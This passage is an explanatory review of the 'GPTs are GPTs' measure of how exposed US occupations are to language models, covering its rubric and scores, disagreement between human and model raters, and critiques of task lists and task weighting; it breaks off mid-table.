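# The "GPTs are GPTs" measure of job exposure to language models, and its critics

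## How the paper scores a job's exposure

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what text comes next. It can answer questions, summarise or translate documents, and write computer code. Most people first used one through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. A few months later, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to measure how much of American work these models could affect. It broke each occupation into tasks. People and a language model then labelled each task according to whether a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality.

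"GPTs are GPTs" came out on 17 March 2023, and a shorter version appeared in *Science* in June 2024. Three of the paper's four authors, Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and Pamela Mishkin, worked at OpenAI, so they were assessing their employer's product. The fourth, Daniel Rock, was at the University of Pennsylvania.

The four researchers say they were struck less by the progress of the models than by the software people were building around them. "GPTs are GPTs" therefore separates what a model can do alone from what it could do with additional software. The paper calls a task "exposed" if a model could speed it up enough to pass the test. Exposure does not indicate whether the worker will be helped or replaced.

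### A job as a list of tasks

The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database describes occupations by the tasks people do in them. The version that Eloundou and colleagues used covers 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. For example, acute care nurses set up and monitor ventilators and catheters, and online merchants e-mail customers to confirm that a transaction has gone through. O\*NET also lists 2,087 detailed work activities, which are actions that tasks in several occupations can share, such as executing financial transactions.

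Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks because a new technology rarely takes over a whole job at once. A program that drafts letters, for example, changes only part of a secretary's work. If the task list represents the job fairly, which is a big assumption, judging each task separately and adding up the results gives a score for the job.

### The rubric

Raters label tasks with a specific model in mind, which the rubric describes as OpenAI's most powerful language model. It takes in and produces text, works on tasks whose context fits into 2,000 words, and knows no facts from the past year unless the user supplies them. The imagined user is a worker of average skill with a laptop and whatever software or hardware the task mentions. Work is of "equal quality" if the person who receives it would not notice or care that a model had helped.

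Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters can easily picture a half, and because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the estimates and wanted to leave some margin. The resulting measure is coarse. A task that a model shortens by 40% counts as unexposed, and a task cut from a day to a minute counts the same as one cut from a day to half a day.

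There are four labels:

- E0, not exposed. Inspectors and testers adjust, clean or repair faulty products, and more than half of that needs hands.
- E1, exposed to the model alone. Computer scientists apply theoretical expertise to create new technology. The rubric's explanation is that the model absorbs the theory in training and the user can type in the rest.
- E2, exposed only with further software built on the model. Allergists prescribe medication such as antihistamines. The model can suggest diagnoses and write the prescription, but a human still has to make the final decision.
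- E3, exposed given a system that can read and make images. The rubric has no sample task here, only capabilities such as reading text from PDFs. The label exists to make rating easier, and Eloundou and colleagues count E3 as E2 in every analysis.

The E1 example is generous about what a model could do in early 2023. The E2 example is odd because the obstacle is the need for a doctor's judgement, which software does not remove. Another of the rubric's E2 examples is negotiating contracts, where the stated difficulty is that many people would have to agree to use a new tool. The label therefore covers at least three situations: software that nobody has written yet, decisions that a person must sign off, and habits that a whole group would have to change. This breadth matters because the paper's results depend heavily on E2.

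### From labels to three scores

O\*NET marks many tasks as "core" to an occupation and others as "supplemental". In the main occupation scores a core task carries twice the weight of a supplemental one, and the weights within an occupation add up to one. Writing E1 and E2 for the weighted shares of tasks with those labels, the three scores are:

alpha = E1

beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2

zeta = E1 + E2

Alpha is meant as a lower bound and counts only what the model can do alone. Zeta is meant as an upper bound and also counts, in full, what the model could do with added software. Beta is halfway between them, and Eloundou and colleagues use it unless they specify another measure.

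Take an invented occupation, a grants officer at a small foundation, with five tasks.

| Task | Kind | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to applicants | core | E1 | 2/8 |
| Search the foundation's files for similar past grants | core | E2 | 2/8 |
| Visit funded projects in person | core | E0 | 2/8 |
| Translate application forms | supplemental | E1 | 1/8 |
| Summarise annual reports longer than 2,000 words | supplemental | E2 | 1/8 |

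The E1 tasks make up 3/8 of the job's total weight, so alpha is 0.375. The E2 tasks make up another 3/8. Beta adds half of that, for 0.5625, and zeta adds all of it, for 0.75. The officer's job is therefore "more than half exposed" under beta and zeta but not under alpha.

### What the headline numbers count

"GPTs are GPTs" is best known for estimating that around 80% of the US workforce could have at least 10% of their tasks affected by language models, and that about 19% could have at least half affected. Both figures rest on beta, so "10% of tasks" is a weighted score rather than a count. A job with ten equally weighted tasks has a beta of 0.10 if one task is E1 and the rest are E0. It also has a beta of 0.10 if two tasks are E2 and the rest are E0, even though the model alone does not pass the test on any of them. A job made up entirely of E2 tasks has a beta of only 0.5, although every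 task in it is exposed.

The other two scores give very different results. By human ratings, the share of workers with over half their tasks exposed is 3% under alpha and 49% under zeta. About 15% of all tasks are E1, and the exposed share rises to 47% by human ratings, or 56% by GPT-4's, when E2 tasks count in full.

Exposure also tends to rise with pay, contrary to a similar earlier measure for machine learning in general, though many low-paid occupations score high. O\*NET sorts occupations into five zones by how much preparation they need. No workers in the lowest zone, which includes dishwashers, are in occupations with a beta above one half. The share is 34.5% in the fourth zone, which includes database administrators and graphic designers, and 26.45% in the fifth, which includes lawyers and pharmacists.

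The *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs* leads with different figures from the 2023 paper. Roughly 1.8% of jobs could have over half their tasks affected by models with simple interfaces and general training (alpha), and just over 46% could once current and likely future software is included (zeta). The nearest figures in the 2023 paper are 2.3% and 47.3% of occupations, with every task weighted equally. Jetha, Liao and colleagues (2026), who apply the published scores to Canadian jobs in *Large language model exposure and precarious occupations*, describe a measure that covers 923 occupations, gives supplemental tasks half weight, and defines its narrower category as a model alone "or with a simple interface". Such differences could easily move a total by a percentage point. The beta figure also changed little, from 19% in the earlier paper to 18.5% of employees in *Study*, heise online's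 news report on the *Science* article.

Tech Brew (2024) reported that AI could "perform" more than half the tasks of 1.8% of jobs, and went on to discuss the risk of future job loss. That is a stronger claim than Eloundou and colleagues made, since they defined exposure as halving the time a task takes. When they labelled tasks themselves, they found that this 50% threshold fell close to the point where a model could do the core of a task or nearly all of it, which partly excuses Tech Brew's wording. But in a passage that Tech Brew quotes, they doubted that anyone can settle in advance whether models will augment jobs or automate them.

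### The argument for a general-purpose technology

The paper's title is a pun on two meanings of "GPT". One is generative pre-trained transformer, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The other is general-purpose technology, economists' term for a technology, such as printing or the steam engine, that spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions that build on it. Eloundou and colleagues argue that language models fit this description.

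"GPTs are GPTs" cites earlier research to show that language models are steadily improving, which few people would now dispute. As evidence of their spread, it uses its own scores, which show some exposure in most occupations. Only 34 occupations, including stonemasons and dishwashers, had no exposed tasks under any of its measures. As evidence that the models lead to further inventions, it compares alpha, which counts the model alone, with zeta, which also counts added software in full. The average across all tasks is 0.32 higher under zeta by human ratings, and 0.42 higher by GPT-4's. Since the average alpha is only about 0.14, the paper concludes that software built on language models could matter more than twice as much as the models alone.

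This last step is weak. Raters were told to choose E2 where it is "easy to imagine" software that would halve the time. Nobody had to build the software, price it or name a firm that was working on it. The gap between alpha and zeta therefore reflects how much useful software the raters could imagine, and more imaginative raters would have produced a wider gap, which would have counted as stronger evidence for the thesis. The same exercise would probably give a wide gap for almost any technology that programmers can build on, such as databases. Some of the gap also has nothing to do with inventing software, because E2 includes the allergist's signature and the negotiators who must all agree to a new tool.

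Eloundou and colleagues have evidence beyond the ratings. By early 2023, Casetext was already helping lawyers search case law, and GitHub Copilot was completing programmers' code. ChatGPT was itself an example of what they describe. Versions of the underlying model had been available to programmers for some time, but use soared only once OpenAI added a simple chat window. They were also careful to write of potential, and they acknowledged that they had not studied adoption systematically. Their conclusion may well be right, but the gap between alpha and zeta supports it less than it appears to.

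### The half weight on E2

Beta depends on the same imagined software but gives E2 tasks half weight. Eloundou and colleagues say they discount these tasks because they need extra investment before anyone saves time on them. That is a sensible reason for some discount, but it doesn't justify 0.5 specifically, and the paper doesn't estimate what the investment would cost or how long it would take. Knowledge at Wharton reports Rock as saying that where a model needs added software, retraining and new ways of managing, the effect on the labour market "will take a while". A reader who cares about the next two years might reasonably want a weight well below one half.

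With a weight of w on E2, the grants officer's score is 0.375 + 0.375w, which is above one half only if w is greater than one third. At a weight of 0.3, the score is 0.4875, and the officer drops out of the "more than half exposed" group even though neither the work nor the technology has changed.

Eloundou and colleagues also report alpha and zeta, which are beta with the weight set to 0 and to 1. But people usually quote the 80% and 19% figures, which Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) call the most widely cited estimate in *AI Exposure Scores*, without the range around them.

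### Re-rating the tasks for the AI of 2026

The labels are also out of date. Lund and colleagues describe the scores as a snapshot of what one generation of models could do in early 2023. They put the best models of mid-2026 about 26% above GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale, though the percentage is only a loose guide because the scale's zero point is a convention. The rubric treats summarising a document of more than 2,000 words, or looking up a recent fact, as something that needs extra software, but ordinary chatbots now do both. Having a newer model apply the old rubric does not fix this, because the rubric still describes what the older models could do. Researchers still use the scores, as Jetha and colleagues did in their Canadian analysis, published in September 2026.

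In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a replacement that keeps the four labels and the 50% threshold but assumes a different AI system. That system is an agent, meaning it can plan and carry out a series of steps. It browses the web, fills in forms, and works in the user's documents, spreadsheets and e-mail, but it has no custom connection to a company's internal systems. Seven openly available language models rated all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in a newer edition of O\*NET. The models received news and research passages about AI, along with survey data on working conditions in the occupation. They had to split each task into parts and label the task by the part that takes up most of the time.

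Six of the seven new raters labelled more tasks as directly exposed (E1) than GPT-4 did in 2023, when it gave 13.5% of tasks that label. But the new raters put only 12% to 24% of tasks into E2 or E3, compared with GPT-4's 41.4%. Some tasks moved up to E1 because software that people had to imagine in 2023 is now part of the standard product. The new raters moved other tasks down to E0. Mouchel and colleagues changed the rubric, the raters and the prompt at the same time, so their comparison with 2023 cannot show how much of the shift comes from better AI.

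They then recalculated how many US workers are in occupations that score above one half, using different weights on E2 and E3. They did this for GPT-4's 2023 labels and for two versions of their own index. The plain version averages the seven raters. The usage-anchored version weights the raters so that the combined score fits recorded use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Most tasks have no recorded use, so the fit gives more weight to the most cautious rater, which lowers the scores.

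| Weight on E2 and E3 | 2023 labels (millions of workers) | 2026 index, plain | 2026 index, usage-anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 labels, the count grows more than thirteenfold from the top row to the bottom. The largest proportional increase is between weights of a quarter and a half. This may partly be because a job whose tasks are all E2 has a score equal to the weight, so at one half it is exactly at the threshold and a single E1 task puts it over. With the plain 2026 index, the count grows only three and a half times over the same range, because fewer labels depend on the weight. Whether exposure has risen or fallen since 2023 also depends on the weight. Both new versions show more exposed workers than the 2023 labels when only direct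 exposure counts, but far fewer when added software counts in full.

The new counts are also uncertain. When the seven models rated the tasks without the passages, the survey data or the instruction to split up each task, the plain count at a weight of one half was 69.0 million workers instead of 39.0 million. All seven models are also fairly small and were judging what much larger ones can do, which Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge may make their ratings conservative.

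They call the weight a choice "that no data can settle", because it expresses how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today. That is right if the index describes the present. But one could also read the weight as a forecast of the chance that somebody builds the software within some number of years, and a forecast can be checked. One would take the tasks that raters labelled E2 in 2023 and count how many can now be done in half the time with an existing product. An agency deciding whom to retrain this year could then base the weight on the products that already exist, while a school planning its courses for the 2030s would want a higher weight.

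## Who rates the tasks, and how much the choice of rater matters

An exposure label is an estimate, because nobody timed workers doing each task with and without a language model. Eloundou and colleagues collected one set of labels from people and another from GPT-4, and the question differed slightly between the two.

The human raters mostly labelled O\*NET's detailed work activities rather than its tasks. The four researchers labelled the activities that clearly need strength or dexterity. Contractors who had reviewed the output of earlier models for OpenAI labelled the rest, along with some individual tasks. The researchers then applied the activity labels to the tasks. The raters mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to. For example, the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both an online merchant e-mailing a receipt and a casino cashier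 cashing cheques at a window, which are very different jobs for a language model.

An early version of GPT-4 labelled every pair of task and occupation. Eloundou and colleagues had slightly changed the human rubric for GPT-4 to bring its answers closer to a sample of human labels, so some of the agreement between GPT-4 and people comes from that adjustment. They treat neither set of labels as the truth, though they present the human results as primary. They also concede that their human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and that good labels would need people who know the work.

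### How far GPT-4 and the human raters agree

The table compares GPT-4's labels with the human labels, and with the labels GPT-4 gave under a second, slightly different prompt. For alpha, two raters agree if both label a task E1 or neither does. For beta, they must choose the same label out of three, and for zeta, they need only agree on whether the task is exposed at all.

| Score | GPT-4 and humans: agreement | Correlation | GPT-4, two prompts: agreement | Correlation |
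|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 80.8% | 0.223 | 91.1% | 0.611 |
| Beta | 65.6% | 0.591 | 76.0% | 0.705 |
| Zeta | 82.1% | 0.654 | 82.4% | 0.680 |

The 80.8% for alpha is much weaker than it looks, because E1 labels are rare. Humans gave that label to about 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to about 14%. Two raters who scattered their labels at random, at those rates, would still agree on about 75% of tasks:

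0.15 × 0.14 + 0.85 × 0.86 = 0.752

Agreement beyond chance is then (0.808 − 0.752) / (1 − 0.752), or about 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is calculated from the paper's rounded figures, which also imply that GPT-4 gave an E1 label to only about a third of the tasks that humans labelled E1. A rater who never used the E1 label would have agreed with the humans on 85% of tasks, compared with 80.8% for GPT-4.

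The same calculation gives about 0.64 for zeta. So people and GPT-4 broadly agree on which tasks are exposed, but not on which of those tasks the model can handle alone. This makes alpha the less reliable score, and the figure of 1.8% of jobs in the *Science* version is based on alpha.

The wording of the prompt also affects GPT-4's ratings. Across 750 occupations, GPT-4's average beta was 0.33 with the main prompt and 0.26 with the second, which was worded slightly differently. The gap between these two averages is larger than the gap between either one and the human average of 0.29.

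Raters agree more closely on whole occupations than on single tasks. An occupation has about 19 tasks on average, so a label that is too high on one task can offset a label that is too low on another. Errors in the same direction do not cancel, though. GPT-4 assigned E2 more often than people did, and under zeta it rated 86 occupations as fully exposed, while the human raters rated 15 that way. Under beta, which gives E2 half weight, GPT-4's scores for the most exposed occupations tend to be lower than the human scores.

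The human and GPT-4 ratings also differ on which occupations are exposed to the model alone. By human ratings, average alpha rises from 0.07 in O\*NET's second-lowest preparation zone, which includes bank tellers, to 0.23 in the highest, which includes lawyers. By GPT-4's ratings, it rises only from 0.12 to 0.13. No occupation is among the five with the highest alpha in both sets of ratings. The humans' five include interpreters, poets and animal scientists, while GPT-4's include mathematicians, correspondence clerks and proofreaders.

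### Three newer models, one rubric

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, tested whether newer models could replace GPT-4 as raters by having three of them apply the same rubric to identical tasks. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement on labels fell as low as 57%. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and reports that average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 and agreement from 57% to 73%.

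The agreement figures are not very surprising, since GPT-4 and the human raters matched on 65.6% of labels. The spread in averages is the new problem, since GPT-4's average beta was close to the human one. That may be partly because the researchers had tuned GPT-4's prompt to human labels.

Popular summaries have mixed up what these numbers measure. The range from 14% to 51% is for average exposure and matches the working paper's 3.6-fold difference. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports it that way and gives a separate range, 3% to 51%, for the share of occupations that a model rates as high-risk. But Yin's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) gives 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure".

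Yin and colleagues then used the competing scores in a standard employment study, which compares how outcomes changed for more and less exposed workers or places. With data on individuals, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on which model had supplied the scores. With data on counties, switching models changed the estimate from negative and statistically significant to positive and insignificant. Yin's article for IZA World of Labor describes this as one model predicting job losses and another predicting gains, which overstates the result because the positive estimate could easily be zero. Still, the findings of published county studies that used one model's scores may depend on which model they chose.

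### The charge of circularity

Yin and her co-authors also object that the design is circular. "The technology being studied serves as the instrument that measures its own reach," they write in a passage that Northwestern University quotes. They say that the resulting biases are inherent in the design, and that updating the scores by running the old rubric through a new model would introduce systematic bias relative to the original scores.

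If a researcher updates the ratings by replacing GPT-4 with a newer model and average exposure rises, the researcher cannot tell from the scores whether AI has improved or the new model rates tasks more generously.

The general charge of circularity needs more support. A model that rates a task classifies a written description by rules that people wrote, without attempting the task itself, and it could make the same mistakes as a person applying those rules. The charge holds only if models misjudge tasks in some way that people do not.

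The available comparisons show little sign that a bias peculiar to language models affects how occupations rank. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, built a British index from the ratings of nine language models. It correlates at 0.758 with the human version of the 2023 scores and at 0.753 with GPT-4's version. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), which scores Chinese job advertisements with a method built on the ratings of fourteen models, reports correlations of 0.73 with the human zeta scores and 0.77 with GPT-4's. If models shared such a bias, the correlations with GPT-4's scores should have exceeded those with the human scores by a larger margin. Correlations would not, however, reveal a tendency of all models to rate everything too high. The human scores also come from a small group of people, all of whom either helped write the 2023 paper or worked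 as contractors for OpenAI.

Some of the instability may come from the rubric rather than the raters. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* uses a different rubric, in which models rate how feasible it would be to train an AI system on a task by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score). Occupation scores from Gemini 3.8 Flash correlate at 0.971 with those from GPT-5.6 Luna and at 0.965 with those from GLM-5.3. The models also decide whether each task is physical, and they agree on about 94% to 95% of tasks, which probably helps the scores match. Despite the high correlations, GLM-5.3's average score is 33.1, against 29.0 for Gemini.

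### Nine models rate British jobs

Henseke and colleagues found the same split between rankings and levels on a larger scale. They took 44 work activities from a survey of British workers and had nine language models, from three companies and several generations, rate each activity separately for 25 groups of occupations, a total of 1,100 combinations. To score each job, they weighted the ratings by how important workers had said each activity was.

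They also changed the rubric. A time saving of 25% is enough to count as exposure, and the model gives each of the four labels a probability instead of choosing one. "Problem solving", for example, might be partly E1 and partly E0.

The models ranked the combinations fairly consistently, with correlations between pairs of models from 0.74 to 0.92. But the share of British jobs scoring above one half ranged from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another, while average exposure varied far less, from 0.29 to 0.46. A fixed cut-off exaggerates differences between raters when many jobs score close to it, because slightly higher scores from one model can push many of those jobs above it. Headline figures such as "19% of workers have at least half their tasks exposed" also use a fixed cut-off.

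Henseke and colleagues then tested which changes to the rating process alter the ranking most. Running the same model again made little difference, with reliability (maximum 1) of 0.96 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.89 for GPT-4o. Reliability fell to 0.85 with small changes to the prompt, 0.76 when switching between companies, and 0.75 when switching between versions of Google's own model. Researchers who use one company's models for consistency therefore gain little if they switch to each new version.

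Changing the rubric affected the ratings more than any of these. One model's ratings under the original rubric, which gives each task one label, had a correlation of only 0.57 with its ratings under the new rubric. The correlation between any two of the nine models under the new rubric was higher.

### Carrying the disagreement into the estimates

Since no model is the obvious authority, Henseke and colleagues run every analysis nine times, once with each model's scores. They use a job's rank instead of its score, which avoids the unstable levels. They report all nine estimates and also their average, with a margin of error that includes the disagreement between models. If W is the average sampling variance of the nine estimates and B is the variance between them, the total is

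W + (1 + 1/9) × B

The formula comes from a method for handling missing survey answers. The researchers call its use here a convenience, because the nine models are not a random sample of all possible raters.

They tried the procedure on pay and on job advertisements, in both cases comparing an occupation at the 25th percentile of exposure with one at the 75th.

For pay, the researchers used survey data on 279,709 British employees. From 2023 to early 2026, hourly pay in the more exposed occupation was about 2% lower, relative to the less exposed one, than in 2022. The estimated drop was between 1.8% and 2.2% for all nine models, and disagreement between them accounts for only about a twentieth of the total variance, so the choice of model made almost no difference. The pay gap between the two kinds of occupation had already narrowed between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the result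 does not mean that AI lowered pay.

The results for job advertisements were much less stable. After 2022, new postings fell by roughly 13% in the more exposed occupation relative to the less exposed one, and the direction was again the same with all nine models' ratings. The researchers then adjusted for how easily each occupation's work can be done from home, which is closely related to exposure. After that adjustment, the estimates were significant and positive with seven models' ratings and small and negative with the other two, and the average was indistinguishable from zero. Differences between models accounted for 98% of the variance. A team using only GPT-4o's ratings would have found no relationship, but with ratings from any of the seven it would have concluded that exposed jobs were gaining vacancies.

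The adjustment has this effect because exposure and remote work overlap so much. Holding remote work fixed removes most of what the nine models agree on and leaves mostly what they disagree on. The advertising data also include over a million observations, so sampling error is too small to obscure the disagreement.

### An error that all the models share

Averaging nine models raises the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 to 0.96. But reliability means only that another, similar panel would give much the same answer. Henseke and colleagues write each rating as a sum:

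rating = true exposure + error shared by all models + error particular to this model + noise

Averaging the models' ratings shrinks the last two terms but leaves the shared error unchanged. If every model rates a task 0.2 too high, the average is also 0.2 too high, and the models' agreement makes it look trustworthy. Such an error is plausible because language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which contain years of articles about the jobs that AI will supposedly transform.

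This problem would also be hard to detect with a survey. Workers read the same articles, and may be quicker to call a program "AI" when it helps with the kind of work AI is known for. Ratings and survey answers would then match partly because both reflect the same media coverage.

A newer model's training data may also include accounts of how people use AI, so its ratings may partly reflect existing use rather than predict it. Henseke and colleagues tested for this by checking whether later versions of a model gave higher ratings than earlier ones to tasks that people were already bringing to Claude. One of six comparisons, between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed a significant shift in that direction. The shift could come from such training data or from a better assessment of the tasks.

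### Combining different measures

A panel can at least include measures that do not come from language models. Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, start with six measures. Four are ratings that GPT-4, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 gave under the 2023 rubric. The fifth, by Felten, Raj and Seamans, links progress in AI to the abilities each occupation requires. The sixth, by Webb, counts overlaps between task descriptions and the text of AI patents.

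The method treats each measure as a noisy reading of one true exposure that nobody observes. In its simplest form, one divides the measures into two groups and averages each group. Let the first average respond to true exposure with strength a and the second with strength b, and let k be the effect of exposure on employment. If true exposure has a variance of 1 and the errors in the two groups are unrelated, then

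covariance of employment with the first average = k × a

covariance of employment with the second average = k × b

covariance of the two averages = a × b

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third cancels the unknown strengths and leaves k². Ogut and Yin extend this to measures that stretch some parts of the scale more than others, and calculate how large an error this could cause.

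Used one at a time, the six measures give employment coefficients from −0.262, with Claude's ratings, to +0.023, with Webb's patent measure, which is why the paper says estimates differ "by a factor of eleven". Webb's measure accounts for nearly all of the spread. The other five coefficients lie between −0.262 and −0.197, and all are significant. Before looking at employment, the researchers ran a statistical screen and found that Webb's measure captured something different from the others. Combining the remaining five gives −0.239, with a plausible range of −0.419 to −0.064.

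In these results, language models' ratings appear to agree more closely than Yin's other work suggests. Northwestern University quotes Yin as saying that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other". But in Ogut and Yin's analysis, ratings from the same four models all load on a single common factor at 0.90 or higher, which implies correlations between them of roughly 0.8 or more.

The method's weak point is its assumption that errors in the two groups are unrelated. Four of the five measures come from language models applying the same rubric to the same task descriptions, so some shared error seems likely. Shared error that is unrelated to employment inflates the covariance between the two averages and pulls the estimate towards zero. Ogut and Yin acknowledge that a distortion common to every source is undetectable. They also do not interpret −0.239 as the effect of AI on jobs,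 since more and less exposed occupations were already following different trends before 2022, largely because of the pandemic.

### Giving the rater something to read

Another remedy is to give the model evidence to read before it rates a task. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, argue that nobody should base policy on ratings a model has produced from memory. For this paper, which preceded their seven-model index, they collected over 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts. A search system picked out passages relevant to each task, and three openly available models read them before rating the task.

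Turning up the randomness of a model's output changed the label for more than 20% of tasks when the model worked without the passages, but for under 1.6% when it had them. Where the two methods gave different labels, both human and AI judges preferred the evidence-based label in over 72% of cases.

The gain in consistency is large, but models that use the same articles may also repeat the same mistakes, and press coverage of AI tends to be optimistic. Mouchel and colleagues try to counter this with survey data on working conditions, such as how much a job depends on meeting people in person. The AI judges' preference is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because each label came with its written justification, and a justification that cites evidence will tend to look better whether or not the label is right.

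The researchers' other test compares the scores with recorded use of Claude. Reading the passages raised the correlation by 3.5% to 9.2%, depending on the model. But recorded use overrepresents computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and only 3.4% of US employment, according to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026). A rating can therefore match Claude's records more closely just by better reflecting how programmers use it.

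## What the official task list captures and what it leaves out

Raters score a line of text from O\*NET that describes a task, whatever they read beforehand. The Department of Labor surveys workers in each occupation about a list of these tasks, asking whether they do each one, how important it is, and how often they do it, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". According to *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a task is core if at least 67% of workers call it relevant and its importance averages at least 3 out of 5. Up to a third of the people in an occupation may therefore never do a given core task.

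Labelling shared work activities instead of tasks saved the human raters effort, but a single label could cover work as different as an online merchant's and a casino cashier's. Eloundou and colleagues noticed such discrepancies and collected extra labels where raters disagreed most.

### One label per task

Economists usually define a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output", a definition quoted in *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI* (2025). This definition doesn't specify how large a task should be. One O\*NET task is e-mailing customers to confirm their orders, while another covers setting up, operating and monitoring ventilators, catheters and several other devices, but each gets one exposure label.

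Take the invented grants officer again, whose core task of visiting funded projects is E0. Suppose a visit takes six hours and writing it up takes two, and a model cuts the writing to half an hour. The whole task falls from 8 hours to 6.5, a saving of 19%, so it stays E0. If the list had a separate line for the write-up, that line would be E1. The list could also separate the travel from the rest of the visit, which would add another E0 task. With double weight for every core task, the officer's scores are:

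| How the list describes the visits | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task: visit and write up (E0) | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0.75 |
| Two tasks: visit (E0); write up (E1) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Two tasks: travel (E0); inspect and write up (E0) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The officer does the same work in every row, but beta is above one half in the first two and below it in the third. The third is lower only because it lists an unexposed activity on two lines instead of one.

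Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that some parts of a task may be easier to automate than others. Mouchel and colleagues told their models to label each task by the part that takes longest. This stops a quick piece of paperwork from deciding the label, but it also means the label doesn't reflect the paperwork. Their usage-anchored index rates 304 of the 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use as E0. Most of the 304 include some drafting or record-keeping, though other work takes up most of the time. The labels may still be right, since people can use AI for a task without halving the time it takes.

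### How much each task should count

The main occupation scores give core tasks double weight, but a task's core status depends on its relevance and importance, not on how much time workers spend on it. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that barbers had "reasonably high exposure" and attributed this to ignoring how much each task matters to the job. Yet their findings barely changed when they used O\*NET's importance ratings in one set of analyses. Those ratings might not help much with barbers anyway because, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, cleaning instruments and cutting hair are both rated highly, though barbers surely spend far longer cutting hair.

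Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, estimate time from the survey's frequency answers. They convert each answer into a yearly count, such as 1 for "yearly or less", 260 for "daily", 780 for "several times daily" and 2,080 for "hourly or more". Workers who never do the task count as zero. Then

task share = average yearly count for the task / sum of those averages for all tasks in the occupation

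A barber's job might have three core tasks: cutting hair hourly, cleaning instruments several times a day, and updating records daily. The old weights count each task as a third of the job, while the new weights count them as 67%, 25% and 8%, respectively. An E1 label on record-keeping therefore adds 0.08 to the job's score instead of 0.33.

According to these shares, an occupation's three largest tasks make up about 31% of its work on average. The shares can also be used to measure exposure in hours or pay. Under GPT-4's 2023 labels, E2 tasks account for 42% of working time but 51% of the wage bill, because better-paid workers do more of them. E1 tasks account for 15% of both.

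The weak point in Bouquet and Sheffi's method is the assumption that every task occurrence within an occupation takes equally long, so a haircut counts for no more time than wiping down a pair of clippers. They assume this because O\*NET does not ask how long a task takes. They tested the assumption by counting more time for each non-routine task than for a routine one. The original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new ones when non-routine tasks took twice as long, and 56% when they took five times as long. They call this robust, but 56% leaves a lot unexplained, and real durations surely differ within each group as well.

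Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to estimate the missing durations. They use GPT-5.2 to compare pairs of tasks within an occupation and pick the one that takes longer each time a worker does it. They turn these comparisons into a ranking, then solve for durations that fit the ranking and, combined with the task frequencies, add up to a seven-hour working day. Ranking an occupation's tasks by frequency alone gives a very different order from ranking them by their estimated share of working time. The two orders are significantly correlated in only 131 of 876 occupations, and in those the average correlation is negative.

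The effect on exposure can be large:

| Occupation | Exposed share of tasks | Exposed share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

A massage therapist's exposed tasks include keeping treatment records and referring clients, which take up little of the day. Actuaries have many unexposed tasks, such as negotiating terms and testifying before public agencies, but they are estimated to spend most of their time on analysis and calculation. When tasks are weighted by the time they take, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations drop off the list. Nine of those 11 are clerical or customer-service jobs, and the occupations that replace them include economists, statisticians and credit analysts.

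These figures are estimates too. When workers in five occupations ranked tasks by how long they take, the researchers' ranking matched the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical worker's own did (correlations of 0.50 to 0.66). But this tested only the order of the tasks, not how much longer one takes than another. The durations also depend on a minimum gap that the researchers impose between neighbouring tasks, and for 64% of occupations they had to drop part of the ranking to find any solution. The direction of the change for massage therapists is easy to believe, but confirming the 89% figure for actuaries would require surveying actuaries.

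### When one task depends on another

Time weights still treat each task as something a worker could hand to AI without affecting the rest of the job. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, instead model work as a sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or have AI attempt it and check the result, trying again until it is right. If each attempt takes t minutes to prompt and check, and succeeds with probability q, the expected time is t/q. The worker can also let AI run several steps in a row and check only the final output. The expected time for such a chain is

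t for the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Every added step makes the whole run more likely to fail, but it saves the worker from doing or checking that step separately. Here is one of the paper's examples, reading its time units as minutes:

| Step | By hand | Prompting and checking one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
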